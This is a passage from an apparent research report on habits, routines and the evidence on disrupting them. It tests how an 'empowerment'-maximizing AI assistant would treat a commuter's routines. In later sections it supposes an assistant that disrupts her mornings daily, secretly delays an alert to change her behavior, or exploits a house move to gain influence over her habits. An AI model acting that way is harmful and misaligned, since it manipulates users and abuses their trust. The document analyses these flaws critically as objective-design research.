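Lai and Gershman tested the compression rule on 200 people online. People saw one of three images at a time and learned by trial and error which of three keys was most likely to earn a reward. In one task, one image appeared three times as often as each of the others. When people got a rarer image wrong, they tended to press the common image's key, although the other wrong key was just as likely to earn a reward. In another task, one key was correct for all three images, and two of the images also had a second correct key. For those two images, people preferred the shared key to the equally good alternative. The preferences were small, but standard learning models, which have no term for overall frequency, do not predict them.

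When Lai and Gershman cut the time limit from 2 seconds to 1, people used simpler policies and earned less. They pressed the most frequent key more often, even when another key was better for the image. A reanalysis of data from 40 other people suggests that memory load has a similar effect. Their preference for frequent keys grew slightly, though unevenly, as they had more images to remember.

These results could mean that people had reached the limit of their capacity or that they did not care to try harder. Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025), in *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making*, ran four experiments that help to distinguish these explanations. In one, a correct response earned either 0.025 or 2.5 cents, and each trial lasted 1.5 seconds however fast people responded. The 119 people in the analysis used more complex policies when the pay was higher, so they must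 have had capacity to spare when it was lower. Their policies were still simpler than those that would have earned them the most, even though responding quickly saved no time. Liu and colleagues conclude that using a more complex policy takes mental effort, apart from any extra time it requires.

In all four experiments, a model in which mental effort rose faster than the number of bits fitted people's behavior better than one in which it rose in proportion. If everyday choices work the same way, a commuter might find it worth the effort to glance at the sky, but not to keep track of the forecast, the roadworks and the ticket prices all at once.

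Liu and colleagues fitted these cost curves after the fact. In the low-pay condition, less than a cent was at stake in total, so their model predicted no effort, but people still made an effort. To fit the data, the researchers had to assume that people valued a correct response at 75% of the higher reward, whatever it paid.

Some evidence also comes from animals. In *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses*, mice turned a wheel to report which side of a screen a pattern was on. A mouse's dopamine response to a reward was weaker when its policy was more complex, which might be how the brain discourages complex policies.

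### Complexity and reaction time

If complex policies take more mental work, they should also take more time. This prediction fits the older Hick-Hyman law, which relates response time to the number of available actions. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* cites the law as one reason to model choice with information theory. In all three of Lai and Gershman's tasks, people with more complex policies responded more slowly, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.67.

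Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to sequences of choices. They modify a standard algorithm for learning by trial and error by subtracting a penalty from the reward at every step. The penalty is higher when the chosen action is much more likely in that situation than overall. They tested the algorithm in two grid worlds where a simulated walker has to reach a goal without falling into a hole or off a cliff. As they raised the penalty, the walker's policy became simpler and its score fell.

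Wu and Sims then gave each square a reaction time, equal to a fixed minimum plus an amount that grew with the difference between the walker's policy on that square and its overall mix of actions. With a high charge, reaction times fell to near the minimum on much of the grid but stayed longer beside the cliff and near the goal or the holes, where a wrong step does the most harm. A commuter with this pattern would walk most of the way to the stop without thinking and slow down at the busy crossing. However, these reaction times follow from the researchers' definition, and Wu and Sims have not yet compared them with those of real people.

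The simulations also suggest that a simple policy can be more robust. Wu and Sims moved the walker through 20 versions of each grid, with 100 attempts at each. With a high charge, the walker's score dropped less whenever the grid changed, but it ended up lower on each version than it did with a low charge.

### Why bits are not the same as effort

Practice can make a complex policy easy. A trained typist presses a different key for almost every letter, which takes several bits per keystroke, but does so with little thought. Lai and Gershman saw something similar in some conditions of their experiment, where people's policies became more complex as they learned while their response times kept falling. Complexity could not explain this, so the model of response time also includes how undecided a person is between actions. Policy complexity does not measure the ease that comes with practice,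 which is a large part of what people mean when they say a habit saves effort.

Habits also depend on cues, whereas a fully compressed policy ignores the situation. Someone who brushes her teeth in the bathroom, makes coffee in the kitchen and turns left at the front door has a complex policy even if every step is a habit, because she does something different in each place. Policy compression can explain why a commuter stops checking the forecast, but not why closing the front door prompts her to walk to the bus stop. Lai and Gershman accept that motor habits may exist alongside the repetition their theory explains.

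It is also unclear how far the laboratory measurements of mental effort apply to daily life. Liu and colleagues note that researchers have no measure of mental effort that works across tasks, and do not know which mental resource people use up. In their experiments, the effort came from memorizing which key went with which image. A person who has known her routes to work for years has little left to memorize, so checking the weather may take her much less effort per bit.

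A decision can take hard mental work even when policy complexity is low. A commuter who compares routes every morning and always picks the bus has a policy complexity of 0, the same as one who takes the bus out of habit. Lai and Gershman distinguish policy complexity from computational complexity, the number of operations it takes to reach a decision, which is higher for the commuter who compares routes. If an assistant made their mornings irregular, the habitual commuter would have to start deciding how to travel, while the other already does so every day.

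## How habits and routines serve goals and well-being

Besides saving effort, a habit can get something done on a day when the person would otherwise forget it or not feel like it. Habits can help in this way even though a habitual response depends little on the person's current goal, because many goals stay the same for years while energy and attention change from hour to hour.

Suppose the bus rider needs a blood-pressure tablet every day and relies on remembering to take it. On 70% of days she has time to think and remembers 95% of the time. On the other 30% she is tired or in a hurry and remembers 60% of the time. She then takes the tablet on 84.5% of days and misses about 57 doses a year. If she formed a habit of taking it at breakfast, and this worked on 95% of days, tired or not, she would miss about 18.

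The habit also makes her more predictable, because she now does what she wants more often. For an assistant that cannot tell when she is tired, this lowers the upper bound on her effective empowerment for this choice from 0.62 bits to 0.29.

The habit could raise or lower her goal-attainment power. Suppose her two possible goals are taking the tablet and skipping it, and without the habit she can always skip it when she wants to. With the exponent set to 2, a habit that never stops her from skipping raises her score from 0.78 bits to 0.93. If the habit makes her swallow the tablet on 20% of the days when she means to skip it, her score falls to 0.63, even if she means to skip it only once in ten years. The measure weights every possible goal equally, so it can count a habit as a loss even when the habit serves the goal she nearly always has.

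### How a habit can work without a goal in mind

Most habits grow out of actions that once worked, and they stay useful as long as the person's goals and circumstances stay the same. Wood and Neal point out that people can also come to associate a setting with an action unintentionally. For example, someone might get into the habit of snacking at work because a colleague keeps biscuits on the next desk.

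*How Do People Adhere to Goals When Willpower Is Low?* (Neal, Wood and Drolet, 2013) describes an experiment with habitual runners which suggests that a setting can bring a habit to mind without the goal behind it. The experimenters flashed up the place where each person usually ran, such as a forest or a gym, too briefly to notice. The runners then recognized the words "running" and "jogging" faster. Flashing up their stated reasons for running, such as health or weight, had no such effect.

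### Falling back on habits when willpower is low

If habits do not depend on having a goal in mind, they should persist when people lack the energy to pursue their goals deliberately. Neal and colleagues tested this in five studies.

| People | What lowered self-control | What happened to strong habits |
|---|---|---|
| 65 students, over 10 weeks | Exam weeks | Good breakfast and newspaper habits rose from 0.28 to 0.43 (out of 2 possible occasions), bad ones from 0.55 to 1.05 |
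| 72 students, over 4 days | Using the other hand for everyday tasks on 2 of the days | Habits that helped or hindered people's own goals both became more likely |
| 59 business students | A midterm exam | People more often chose their usual snack, healthy or not |
| 134 people online | Writing for 3 minutes without repeating a word | People more often chose their usual snack, healthy or not |
| 164 students | Nothing (a questionnaire measured self-control) | People with less self-control spent more of their exam preparation on their most habitual methods |

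The four-day study is the most informative about whether habits serve goals, because participants named their own goals and the actions that helped or hindered them. They performed 56% of the helpful actions whether or not they were using the wrong hand. They performed 52% of the unhelpful ones when using the wrong hand and 48% otherwise, a difference that may have been due to chance. On wrong-hand days, they performed more of their strong habits, both helpful and unhelpful, and slightly fewer of the helpful actions that were not habits, although both changes in helpful actions were borderline.

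The other studies have weaknesses. Exam weeks bring time pressure and stress as well as fatigue. Students almost stopped reading the comics and the business pages in those weeks, so Neal and colleagues excluded both from the main analysis. With both included, the overall result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

In the snack experiment with business students, the exam appeared to raise the chance of choosing a strongly habitual snack by 28 percentage points if the snack was unhealthy and 21 if it was healthy. These figures probably exaggerate the increase, because the equation behind them has no separate term for habit strength. It gives people who had not yet taken the exam an 8% chance of choosing any given snack, habitual or not, although everyone had to pick one of four. A separate analysis that did account for habit strength still found an increase. People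 liked the snacks no better after the exam than before it.

Psychologists disagree about why self-control runs short. Neal and colleagues treat willpower as a limited resource that people use up. *Willpower as Cultural Construct* cites criticism of that metaphor, and *Beliefs about willpower moderate the effect of previous day demands* contrasts it with William James's view that people have plenty of energy but differ from day to day in how much of it they use. The finding that people fall back on habits when self-control is low could hold under either view, since someone who is distracted or unwilling to make an effort would also tend to do the usual thing.

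Timing matters when an assistant disrupts a person's habits. Neal and colleagues suggest working on bad habits when self-control is likely to be high. By the same reasoning, an assistant that disrupted a good habit during an exam week would remove it when the person had the least self-control to make up for its loss.

### Habits as a substitute for self-control

Several studies suggest that people with a lot of self-control often have less temptation to resist, because they have better habits. *Effortless inhibition* found that habit strength helped to explain why people with more self-control ate fewer unhealthy snacks.

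According to *How Does Self-Control Promote Health Behaviors?*, Galla and Duckworth found in 2015 that habits accounted for links between self-control and healthy eating, exercise and sleep. When they followed people over time, habits also explained why those with more self-control were more likely to reach their goals for practicing meditation. Students with stronger study habits had higher grades and stayed in college longer, and adults with stronger healthy habits said that avoiding unhealthy behavior took less effort.

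These analyses test whether self-control predicts the outcome less well once habits are taken into account. They do not establish that the habits caused the outcome. The outcome could also affect the habits, since a student whose courses are going well may find it easier to sit down at the same desk every evening.

Studies that follow the same people as their habits grow provide stronger evidence. *App-Based Habit Building Reduces Motivational Impairments During Studying* (Stojanovic, Grund and Fries, 2020) followed 91 students who built study habits using a phone app. After each session, the students rated how much they had wanted to do something else. They also rated their motivational interference, which covers bad mood, distraction, thoughts about other activities, switching tasks and difficulty finishing.

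For each extra point of automaticity that students reported in one session, on a scale from 0 to 10, their wish to do something else was 0.2 points lower in the next session and interference was 0.1 points lower. Because automaticity was rated a session earlier, it is less likely that these results only reflect pleasant sessions feeling more automatic. But the study had no comparison group, and only 57 of the 91 students completed at least 21 sessions. Students who disliked their new habit may have dropped out, which would make the later sessions look better.

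Students with more self-control developed more automatic study habits, but they did not report fewer competing wishes or less interference. Their existing study habits statistically accounted for this greater automaticity. This fits the idea that self-control helps people set up habits more than it helps them suppress impulses during the activity.

Confidence may also be part of the process. In a later analysis of 265 habits tracked by users of a public version of the app, Stojanovic and colleagues found that confidence in a habit predicted greater automaticity the next time, and automaticity predicted greater confidence. A person who loses a routine might therefore also lose some confidence that she can keep one.

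*Don't Mind If I Do* offers a rival explanation of what self-control does. People with more self-control felt less resistance to eating healthily and to studying or working, and this lower resistance explained their better behavior. The pattern did not appear for exercise. Habit could be one reason for the lower resistance, but people may also differ in how unpleasant they find these activities in the first place.

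### Does it help to keep the setting the same?

An assistant could leave someone's habit alone but keep changing when and where she performs it. Stojanovic, Grund and Fries (2022), in *Context Stability in Habit Building Increases Automaticity and Goal Attainment*, tested something close to this by having 95 students build a study habit over six weeks. One group kept to the same place and point in the day, while the other had to keep changing both, so that at least the last five places and times were all different.

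The instructions worked, since the first group rated the stability of their setting at 8.1 out of 10 and the second rated theirs at 3.0, but the two groups still ended up very similar.

| Average | Stable setting | Changing setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions completed | 27.7 | 24.6 |
| Automaticity (0 to 10) | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Share of the session's goal attained | 75% | 73% |

Neither automaticity nor goal attainment differed significantly between the groups. The study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The estimate for goal attainment is compatible with an advantage of about 9 percentage points for either group.

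The positive result in the title comes from comparing sessions from the same person. In the stable group, goal attainment was 4.9 percentage points higher, and automaticity slightly higher, when a session's setting was one point closer to the usual one. The changing group showed no such relationship. In a second dataset, from 218 users of the public app, goal attainment was about 2 percentage points higher when the setting was rated 10 points more similar on a 100-point scale.

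Other events could partly explain these differences. A student who studies in an unfamiliar place may be there because she is traveling or ill, which would also interfere with her work. Still, the pattern suggests that a changed setting matters more to people used to a stable one, like the bus rider, than to people whose days have always varied.

The students in the changing group also had help they would not have in ordinary life. They received course credit and daily reminders, and they had to choose a time and place before each session, which may have helped them remember the task. Stojanovic and colleagues think that people without this support might be more likely to fail to start.

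### If-then plans as deliberate automaticity

Implementation intentions are if-then plans, such as "When I put down my coffee cup, I will take my tablet." They let people choose a cue on purpose instead of waiting for repetition to create one. *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions* (Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer, 2015) describes two ways such a plan might work. The person becomes quicker to notice the cue, and the cue brings the action to mind without a further decision.

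A meta-analysis of 94 studies with more than 8,000 participants found that plans improved goal attainment by 0.65 standard deviations on average. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average person with a plan would do better than about 74% of people without one. Most of the comparison groups had set the same goal, so the benefit came from adding the plan.

In one experiment, people had the goal of collecting a food coupon on their way from the laboratory to the cafeteria. Of those who had also planned when, where and how to do it, 80% collected the coupon, compared with 50% of those who had only the goal. The planners had also been faster to recognize words describing the planned situation, and this difference statistically explained their higher collection rate.

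Dual-task experiments test whether a plan still works when people are busy. In the most demanding version, participants did a tracking task while responding to certain signals and ignoring others. Both tasks required looking and moving, so they competed for the same attention. People who had made a plan for a particular signal responded to it faster, with no measurable loss in tracking compared with other participants.

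Other experiments in the same review did find a drawback. A meta-analysis of memory for future tasks found that plans helped people remember the tasks but slowed whatever else they were doing. In another experiment, people listening to one headphone channel did worse when the cue from their plan came through the channel they were ignoring. A cue that reliably starts an action may therefore also interrupt people at the wrong moment.

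Plans also seem to help people start something more than they help them keep it going. Gollwitzer (2015), in *Setting One's Mind on Action*, lists successes such as remembering a flu shot or starting a low-fat diet, but notes that staying on a diet takes continued effort, which anxiety or overwork can undermine. Repetition could help, because a plan that a person carries out daily in the same setting can become a habit.

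Plans are a gentler tool for an assistant than habits because people can drop them more easily. But both depend on a cue, so an assistant that rearranged the rider's breakfast could disrupt her plan to take the tablet, even if it left the tablet where it was.

### Habits of self-control in children

Making an effort can itself be a habit. Niebaum, Zengilowski and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive habits*, apply this idea to executive functions, the mental skills people use to hold goals in mind, resist impulses and switch between tasks. They propose that children who repeatedly use these skills in a given setting come to use them there more readily and with less effort.

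Habits seem to affect how long children will wait for a reward. In Japan, people customarily wait until everyone has food before they eat, and Japanese children waited longer for food than for a gift. American children, who are used to waiting to open presents, did the opposite. This reversal suggests that waiting doesn't depend only on a general capacity for self-control. Parents' ratings of the Japanese children's ability to inhibit impulses were also related to how long the children waited for gifts, but not to how long they waited for food.

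Comparisons between countries do not rule out other explanations, and the matching pattern in the American children was not statistically significant. Niebaum and colleagues mostly reinterpret existing findings, and they say there is still no direct evidence that study habits reduce the effort of self-control. If they are right, though, an assistant that planned a child's homework for her every day would relieve her of a chore but also deprive her of practice in planning.

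### Medication, memory, sleep and meaning

The evidence so far concerns particular habits. People also claim that a regular life as a whole has benefits, but fewer experiments have tested this, and less directly.

The evidence is strongest for taking medication. In the studies that Wieber and colleagues review, if-then plans helped people with epilepsy and people who had had a stroke to keep taking their medicine. Older adults with weaker reasoning or executive abilities forgot fewer blood-pressure checks when they had such a plan. These results support tying a task to a fixed cue, which a daily routine provides, but they do not show that the rest of the day needs to be regular.

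Routines might also help people with cognitive decline stay independent, because familiar cues can remind them what to do. In the same review, people with memory impairments from neurological damage forgot fewer planned tasks in a laboratory test when they used if-then plans, but such a test is very different from living alone with dementia. Routines such as making breakfast and getting ready for bed feel effortless to most people because they are well practiced, but they still need some executive control. Niebaum and colleagues note that patients with frontal lobe damage, who have trouble with executive functions, struggle with these tasks.

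Routines could plausibly improve sleep through their effect on the body clock. Stojanovic and colleagues explain that light is the main signal that sets this clock and that meals and exercise also affect it. Someone who gets up, eats and walks to the bus stop at the same times every day gives her body consistent signals. But people who sleep well also find it easier to get up at the same time, so a link between regular days and good sleep could run in either direction.

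Heintzelman and King reported in 2019 that people who like routine tend to find their lives more meaningful, but it is unclear whether routine is the cause. Routine might make life feel coherent. It is also easier to keep up for someone with a steady job, good health and people to eat dinner with, all of which could make life meaningful on their own. Self-control could contribute to both routine and meaning, since Galla and Duckworth suggest that people with more of it arrange their surroundings to make regular behavior possible.

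To separate these explanations, researchers would have to assign people to more or less regular lives. The study with 95 students did this for one small part of the day and found no clear average benefit, although it measured automaticity and goal attainment rather than well-being.

### Monotony, rigidity and invented reasons

People do not always want to repeat even a good habit. Neal and colleagues suggest that departing from one takes self-control, as when a habitual salad eater tries a new pizza restaurant on a colleague's recommendation. In their account, good habits increase on tiring days partly because people are less able to do something different. A person who ate the same breakfast throughout the exams may therefore have had a healthier but duller week.

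A desirable habit can also narrow what people consider. According to the Templeton Foundation, Wood and her colleagues used a computer game to train people to choose carrots as a snack, and the participants kept choosing carrots when chocolate was also available. Wood interprets this as the participants essentially ignoring the chocolate. This helps if they wanted to eat less chocolate, but the same mechanism could make a commuter overlook a better route.

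The most difficult objection is that people may overestimate how well their habits match their goals. Neal and colleagues suggest that people can mistake the ease of a familiar action for liking it, or infer that they intend something because they do it often. The runners believed that health and weight motivated them, but only the usual place brought running to mind. When people in a diary study say they intended most of what they did, they may have come up with some of those intentions afterward to explain their behavior.

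This weakens the evidence that habits serve goals, but it does not give an assistant grounds to assume that a commuter who says she likes the 8:05 would rather do something else. Her preference can be real even if it grew out of repetition.

### What a person would lose with a routine

If a useful routine disappeared, the person might lose any of the following. The list starts with the loss that has the strongest evidence.

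1. A reliable prompt to act. Many experiments show that tying an action to a cue helps people carry it out, including taking medication. They mostly tested deliberate plans, so the evidence applies best to routines with a clear cue.
2. Something to fall back on when tired or busy. Experiments support this, but they come from one research team, and bad habits provide the same kind of fallback.
3. Fewer competing wishes and a smoother performance. This rests on repeated measurements of the same people, without a comparison group that built no habit.
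4. Progress toward long-term goals, such as good grades or fitness. The links with habits are mostly correlations, which self-control or favorable circumstances could explain.
5. Independence, for someone whose memory is failing. Cues reduce forgetting in short tests, but how much a whole routine adds to independent living is a further question.
6. Regular sleep. The effects of light, meals and exercise on the body clock make this plausible, but good sleep also makes a routine easier to keep.
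7. A sense that life is meaningful. The evidence is an association, and a meaningful life may produce the routine.

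## What happens when routines are broken

When a routine breaks, a person has to build another, decide each day what to do, or go without one. How much the person loses depends largely on how long a new habit takes to form. The person can also benefit from the break if the old routine was bad or unwanted.

### How long a new habit takes to form

The average of 66 days mentioned earlier comes from *How are habits formed* (Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues, 2010). Each of 96 volunteers, most of them postgraduate students, chose something to do once a day after a fixed cue, such as eating fruit with lunch. They kept it up as well as they could for 84 days and rated how automatic it felt on a scale from 0 to 42. Of the 82 people who supplied enough data, 39 had ratings that closely followed a curve that rises quickly and then levels off:

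$$y = a - b\,e^{-cx}$$

Here *y* is automaticity on day *x*, *a* is the plateau, *b* is the total rise and *c* is the speed. The median values of *a*, *b* and *c* were 35, 30 and 0.042. Someone with these values would start at 5, reach 22 on day 20 and 33 on day 66. Half the rise would come in the first 17 days, so a person who has to start again would regain much of the automaticity within a few weeks, but the rest would take much longer.

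The 66-day figure is the median time to reach 95% of the plateau. Individual times ranged from 18 to 254 days, and the longest were extrapolated because the study lasted only 84 days. In the University of Surrey interview *Does it really take 66 days to form a habit?*, Lally answers "No" and stresses the variation.

Missing one day did little harm. Automaticity fell by 0.29 points on average, but once people had performed the action again, it was 0.55 points higher than before the gap, compared with a rise of 0.79 over three days without a gap. Lally and colleagues contrast this with an earlier exercise study in which people who missed a week were less likely to keep exercising. Trying another route for one day would therefore probably do little damage to the bus rider's habit, though a week of irregular mornings might do more.

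*Time to Form a Habit* (Singh, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 studies of health habits with 2,601 participants. Only four reported how long habits took to form. Two of those four found medians of 59 and 66 days, and individual times across the four ranged from 4 to 335 days. In a study of daily stretching, people took an average of 106 days to form the habit if they stretched in the morning and 154 days if they stretched in the evening. The reviewers rated 11 of the 20 studies as having a high risk of bias.

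Many people who try to form a habit never succeed. In the healthy-eating study with the 59-day median, only 23% of participants reached the researchers' threshold for a habit. The median covers only those participants, so it understates the risk of breaking a habit that already works.

Most of these times are based on people's own ratings. In *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation?*, Buyalskaya, Ho and colleagues (2023) instead used over 12 million objective records of gym attendance and over 40 million of handwashing in hospitals. They looked for circumstances that predict what people do. For example, 69% of gymgoers were more likely to go on the same days of the week, according to Caltech's press release, *No Magic Number for Time It Takes to Form Habits*. The study found no fixed time for forming a habit. However, these records show only how regular a behavior is.

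Some staff in the handwashing data may already have had the habit when observation began, which was when hospitals gave them badges that recorded their handwashing. The researchers treated the badges as a disruption after which staff might need to rebuild the habit. The other studies followed new habits, so they are a better guide to replacing a broken routine than to resuming an old one in its old setting, which may be quicker.

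### Students who changed university

Moving to a new place disrupts a habit more than missing a day does, because many cues disappear at once. *Changing Circumstances, Disrupting Habits* (Wood, Tam and Guerrero Witt, 2005) studied the exercise, newspaper-reading and television habits of students who transferred to a new university. These habits survived only when parts of the setting stayed the same. For instance, students who had read the newspaper with other people kept reading it if they still had company.

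The move disrupted habits whether or not they were good for people. Exercising and watching television both depended on the old setting, though most people would want to keep exercising and many would be glad to watch less television.

In some cases, the students then began to act on their current intentions. This helped those who had meant to cut down on television. But a student who wanted to keep exercising had to do so deliberately, without a habit to help on days when she was tired. The students' intentions changed with their circumstances, but not enough to explain why the habits broke. Transferring also brings a new timetable, new friends and new work, any of which could have made an old habit impractical.

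Other researchers see a move as an opportunity. According to the habit discontinuity hypothesis, which Verplanken and Roy tested in a 2016 trial of behavior change after a house move, people change more readily when their old cues are gone. If so, an assistant could wait until the rider moved for her own reasons and then offer her alternatives, without disrupting her routine itself. It would also have more influence over her then, including over which habits she formed next.

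### The London Underground strike

The best evidence that an unwanted disruption can help people comes from a strike on the London Underground on February 5 and 6, 2014. The strike forced many commuters to try new routes, and some changed their behavior permanently, according to *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2017; details in the 2015 working paper).

The strike closed 171 of 270 stations for at least part of the two days. Larcom and colleagues tracked 18,113 travel cards whose owners had used the Underground on every ordinary weekday morning for four weeks and traveled on at least one strike day. They compared people who changed their usual journey during the strike with people who did not.

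The most relevant group for habits is the 6,946 commuters who had made exactly the same journey on all ten working days before the strike. On the last working day in the data, the share using a different journey was 5.4 percentage points higher among those the strike had forced to change their journey than among the rest. Other definitions of who was affected gave differences of 1.2 to 2.8 points. Larcom and colleagues prefer the 5.4-point figure because the other definitions put many affected people in the comparison group.

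On the preferred estimate, about one in 20 affected commuters found a route worth keeping. The other 95% were delayed and got no benefit. Journeys on strike days took 4.5 minutes longer each way, or 18 minutes in total over the two days.

After the strike, the affected commuters saved about 20 seconds per journey on average, counting those who went back to their old route. At 40 seconds a day, the average commuter would need 27 working days to make up the 18 minutes lost, but the data end only six working days after normal service resumed. Larcom and colleagues' conclusion that the strike saved more time than was lost depends on their assumption that people keep a better route for four years. Even then, most of those who lost time would never make it up, because only the few who switched routes benefit.

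Regular commuters seem to have missed a better route partly because the Underground map distorts distances so much that the correlation between real and mapped distances is only 0.22. People who lived where the map was most distorted were generally more likely to change routes after the strike. There was weaker evidence that people on slow lines were too.

An assistant with accurate travel data could provide much of this information without disrupting anyone, but that might not be enough. Many commuters probably already had online journey planners, and a planner may not show how crowded a train feels or whether there is somewhere good for breakfast along the way.

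People may also experiment too little. Larcom and colleagues calculate that a commuter who weighed costs and benefits correctly would refuse a one-day trial of the most promising untested route only if the trial cost her more than about £380, which they consider implausibly high. The figure depends on the four-year assumption and on an estimate of how much commuting lowers life satisfaction, but the argument would fail only if the figure were a large overestimate.

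One commuter had always traveled from Sydenham to Canary Wharf but started from Elverson Road during the strike. When the strike ended and the old route reopened, the commuter could compare the two, alternated between them for a while, and settled on the new one.

### When a habit works against its owner

People with unwanted habits usually know that something is wrong, whereas a commuter with an outdated route may not. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood, 2021) reports that about 70% of smokers say they want to quit, but fewer than one in ten succeed each year. An assistant that weakened a smoker's association between coffee and cigarettes might be doing what she wanted.

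Smoking involves more than habit, however. In *The Addict in Us all* (2014), Dill and Holton distinguish habits such as nail-biting and hair-pulling from the desires behind addiction. The most effective treatment for these habits is habit reversal therapy, in which people monitor the behavior and then learn a different response. Monitoring seems to account for most of the benefit, because someone who notices the habit starting can override it. An assistant could help by telling her when her hand is moving toward her mouth, without making the rest of her day less predictable.

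Noticing is not enough to overcome an addictive desire. On the theory Dill and Holton favor, drugs artificially raise the effect of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, and so create a lasting desire for the drug. Cues can set off this desire long after withdrawal, even in someone who expects no pleasure from the drug and knows it is ruining her life. An assistant could steer a drinker away from the street with her old bar, but another cue could still set off the desire.

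An assistant should be similarly cautious about disrupting compulsions. Linnebank and colleagues cite studies in which cocaine users and people with Tourette syndrome, like those with obsessive-compulsive disorder, had trouble holding back practiced responses. They also cite evidence that stress makes people rely more on habit. An abrupt disruption could therefore backfire, since the stress might strengthen the habit or other bad ones. Someone who wants to be free of a compulsion has reason to seek treatment, which she can agree to and prepare for, whereas an assistant that unexpectedly locks her out of her routine gives her no chance to do either.

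Effective empowerment is a poor guide even when a person wants to lose the habit. Suppose a smoker decides at every coffee break whether to have a cigarette, and each choice affects what happens later. If she always smokes, the choice carries 0 bits. If she smokes half the time, it can carry up to 1 bit, but if she quits for good, it carries 0 bits again. An assistant maximizing effective empowerment would therefore have a reason to help her resist some cigarettes and then a reason to stop her from quitting altogether. Goal-attainment power would count her new ability to refuse a cigarette whenever she wanted to, and would still count it after she quit.

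### One trial or a disruption every day

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on when a disruption stops. A commuter has never tried a certain route, and there is a 5% chance that it is 6 minutes faster than her usual one. She will make the journey on 200 more days. Before she tries the route, the possible discovery is worth

$$0.05 \times 6 \times 200 = 60 \text{ minutes}$$

in expectation. If one forced trial costs her 10 minutes, she comes out 50 minutes ahead on average. She will most likely just lose the 10 minutes, since the chance that the route is no better is 95%.

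The trial is worth making because she can use what she learns on all the days that follow. With *n* days left, the discovery is worth 0.3*n* minutes, so a 10-minute trial saves time overall only if she has at least 34 days left. Someone who changes jobs next month would waste time on it.

If the assistant causes the same disruption every day, she loses 2,000 minutes over the 200 days, or more than 33 hours. She learns on the first morning whether the route is faster, and almost nothing from the other 199. If the disruptions also keep her from settling on the better route, she loses even the 60 minutes that the discovery was worth. Further trials could make sense if other routes had a good enough chance of being faster, but she would soon run out of such routes.

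An objective that rewards variability itself favors disrupting the commute every day over a single trial. If each disruption adds 1 bit to that morning's score, disrupting 200 mornings scores 200 times as much as one trial, even though the daily disruptions waste 33 hours of the commuter's time and the single trial saves her 50 minutes. Effective empowerment can reward variability in this way even if the commuter learned long ago which route she prefers.

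### Questions that decide a case

Whether to disrupt a routine depends on facts that the empowerment score leaves out, most importantly whether the person endorses the routine. A man who enjoys making his wife's coffee endorses that habit, unlike a smoker who has asked for help quitting. A commuter may endorse her route only because she doesn't know of a better one, so the assistant can tell her about the other route and see whether she still prefers her own.

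If she is curious, the assistant should check that the trial is brief and reversible. A single morning's trial is little trouble and probably leaves the habit intact. The assistant should also decide in advance when the trial will end, because "until she has adapted" could mean 18 days for one person and 254 for another.

Who chose the disruption also matters. Willems, one of the researchers who studied the strike, suggested to the University of Cambridge that people perhaps should not mind too much when "others sometimes take decisions for us". But the strikers were not trying to change anyone's route, and the commuters knew why their stations were closed. An assistant that secretly delays an alert is using the rider's trust to change her behavior. If it instead asked whether she would like to try another way to work on Thursday, she would learn as much about the route and could refuse if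 she had an interview that day.

Finally, the effect of breaking a routine depends on whether the person can return to it. The Underground reopened every station, so commuters could go back to their old routes the next morning. The rider can return to the 8:05 only if her pass is still valid, and her habit is more likely to survive if its old cues are still in place. Someone with failing memory may be unable to rebuild a routine once it has lapsed, so even a short trial of a new one could leave them less independent.

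## Changing the objective and testing the result

A designer who wants an empowerment assistant to leave routines alone can change what it maximizes or limit what it may do to raise its score. Each change fixes part of the problem, but most need information about the person that the empowerment objective was meant to make unnecessary.

### Scoring what the person could do

The simplest change is to replace effective empowerment with capacity empowerment. The assistant then has no reason to disrupt the rider's mornings, but it also has little reason to protect them. It may spend its effort on influence that nobody wants.

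The board of switches described earlier is the clearest example, since capacity favors the useless switches over the four goals by 9 bits to 3.70. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also give general formulas. With *m* switches, *N* goals and *T* steps, the two capacities are

$$T \log_2(m+1) \quad \text{and} \quad \log_2(NT+1)$$

The value of the switches grows much faster with time than the value of the goals. Over ten steps, seven switches would be worth 30 bits and the four goals 5.36. The person could use the switches to signal which goal she wants, but identifying one of four goals takes only 2 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that human goals are few and coarse compared with everything a person can affect. For example, people care whether a room is clean, but not where each particle of dust lies.

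The researchers built the board as a worst case. In their random environments, where every outcome was a possible goal, the situation that revealed most about the person's goal ranked, on average, at the 98.3rd percentile for capacity. Capacity may therefore be a fair substitute when someone might want almost anything she can bring about, but a house with hundreds of adjustable settings is closer to the board.

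A designer cannot exclude useless influence by rewarding goal revelation, the information that events carry about what the person wanted. Suppose an app has one button for the bus and one for a taxi, and each works 90% of the time. If someone swaps the wiring, the rider never gets what she asks for, but an observer who knows about the swap can still work out what she wanted. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits in both cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that a score cannot guarantee that she attains any of her goals if it ignores which outcome belongs to which goal.

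### Scoring goals with a model of limited attention

Goal-attainment power falls when the assistant blocks the person's goals or swaps her buttons. A habit can also raise it, if the assistant's model of the person includes her limited attention.

Suppose the rider has five things to do each morning: take her tablet, make coffee, pack lunch, lock the door and travel by the route she wants. She can pay attention to three. Anything she attends to or does by habit succeeds with probability 0.95, and anything else with probability 0.5. If taking the tablet and locking the door are habits, the chance that all five succeed is

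$$0.95^5 = 0.77$$

Without the two habits, it is

$$0.95^3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.21$$

Suppose she has four possible goals, each of which is to get everything done and travel by a particular one of the four routes. With the exponent set to 2, her goal-attainment power is 1.26 bits with the habits and −2.44 bits without them. Removing the cue for either habit would lower this power, which the assistant is trying to raise.

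The objective gives a habit no credit if each goal on the list is a single task. In the model, she would then attend only to the task she was pursuing, so a habit would add nothing. The designer has to include goals that consist of doing several things on the same morning.

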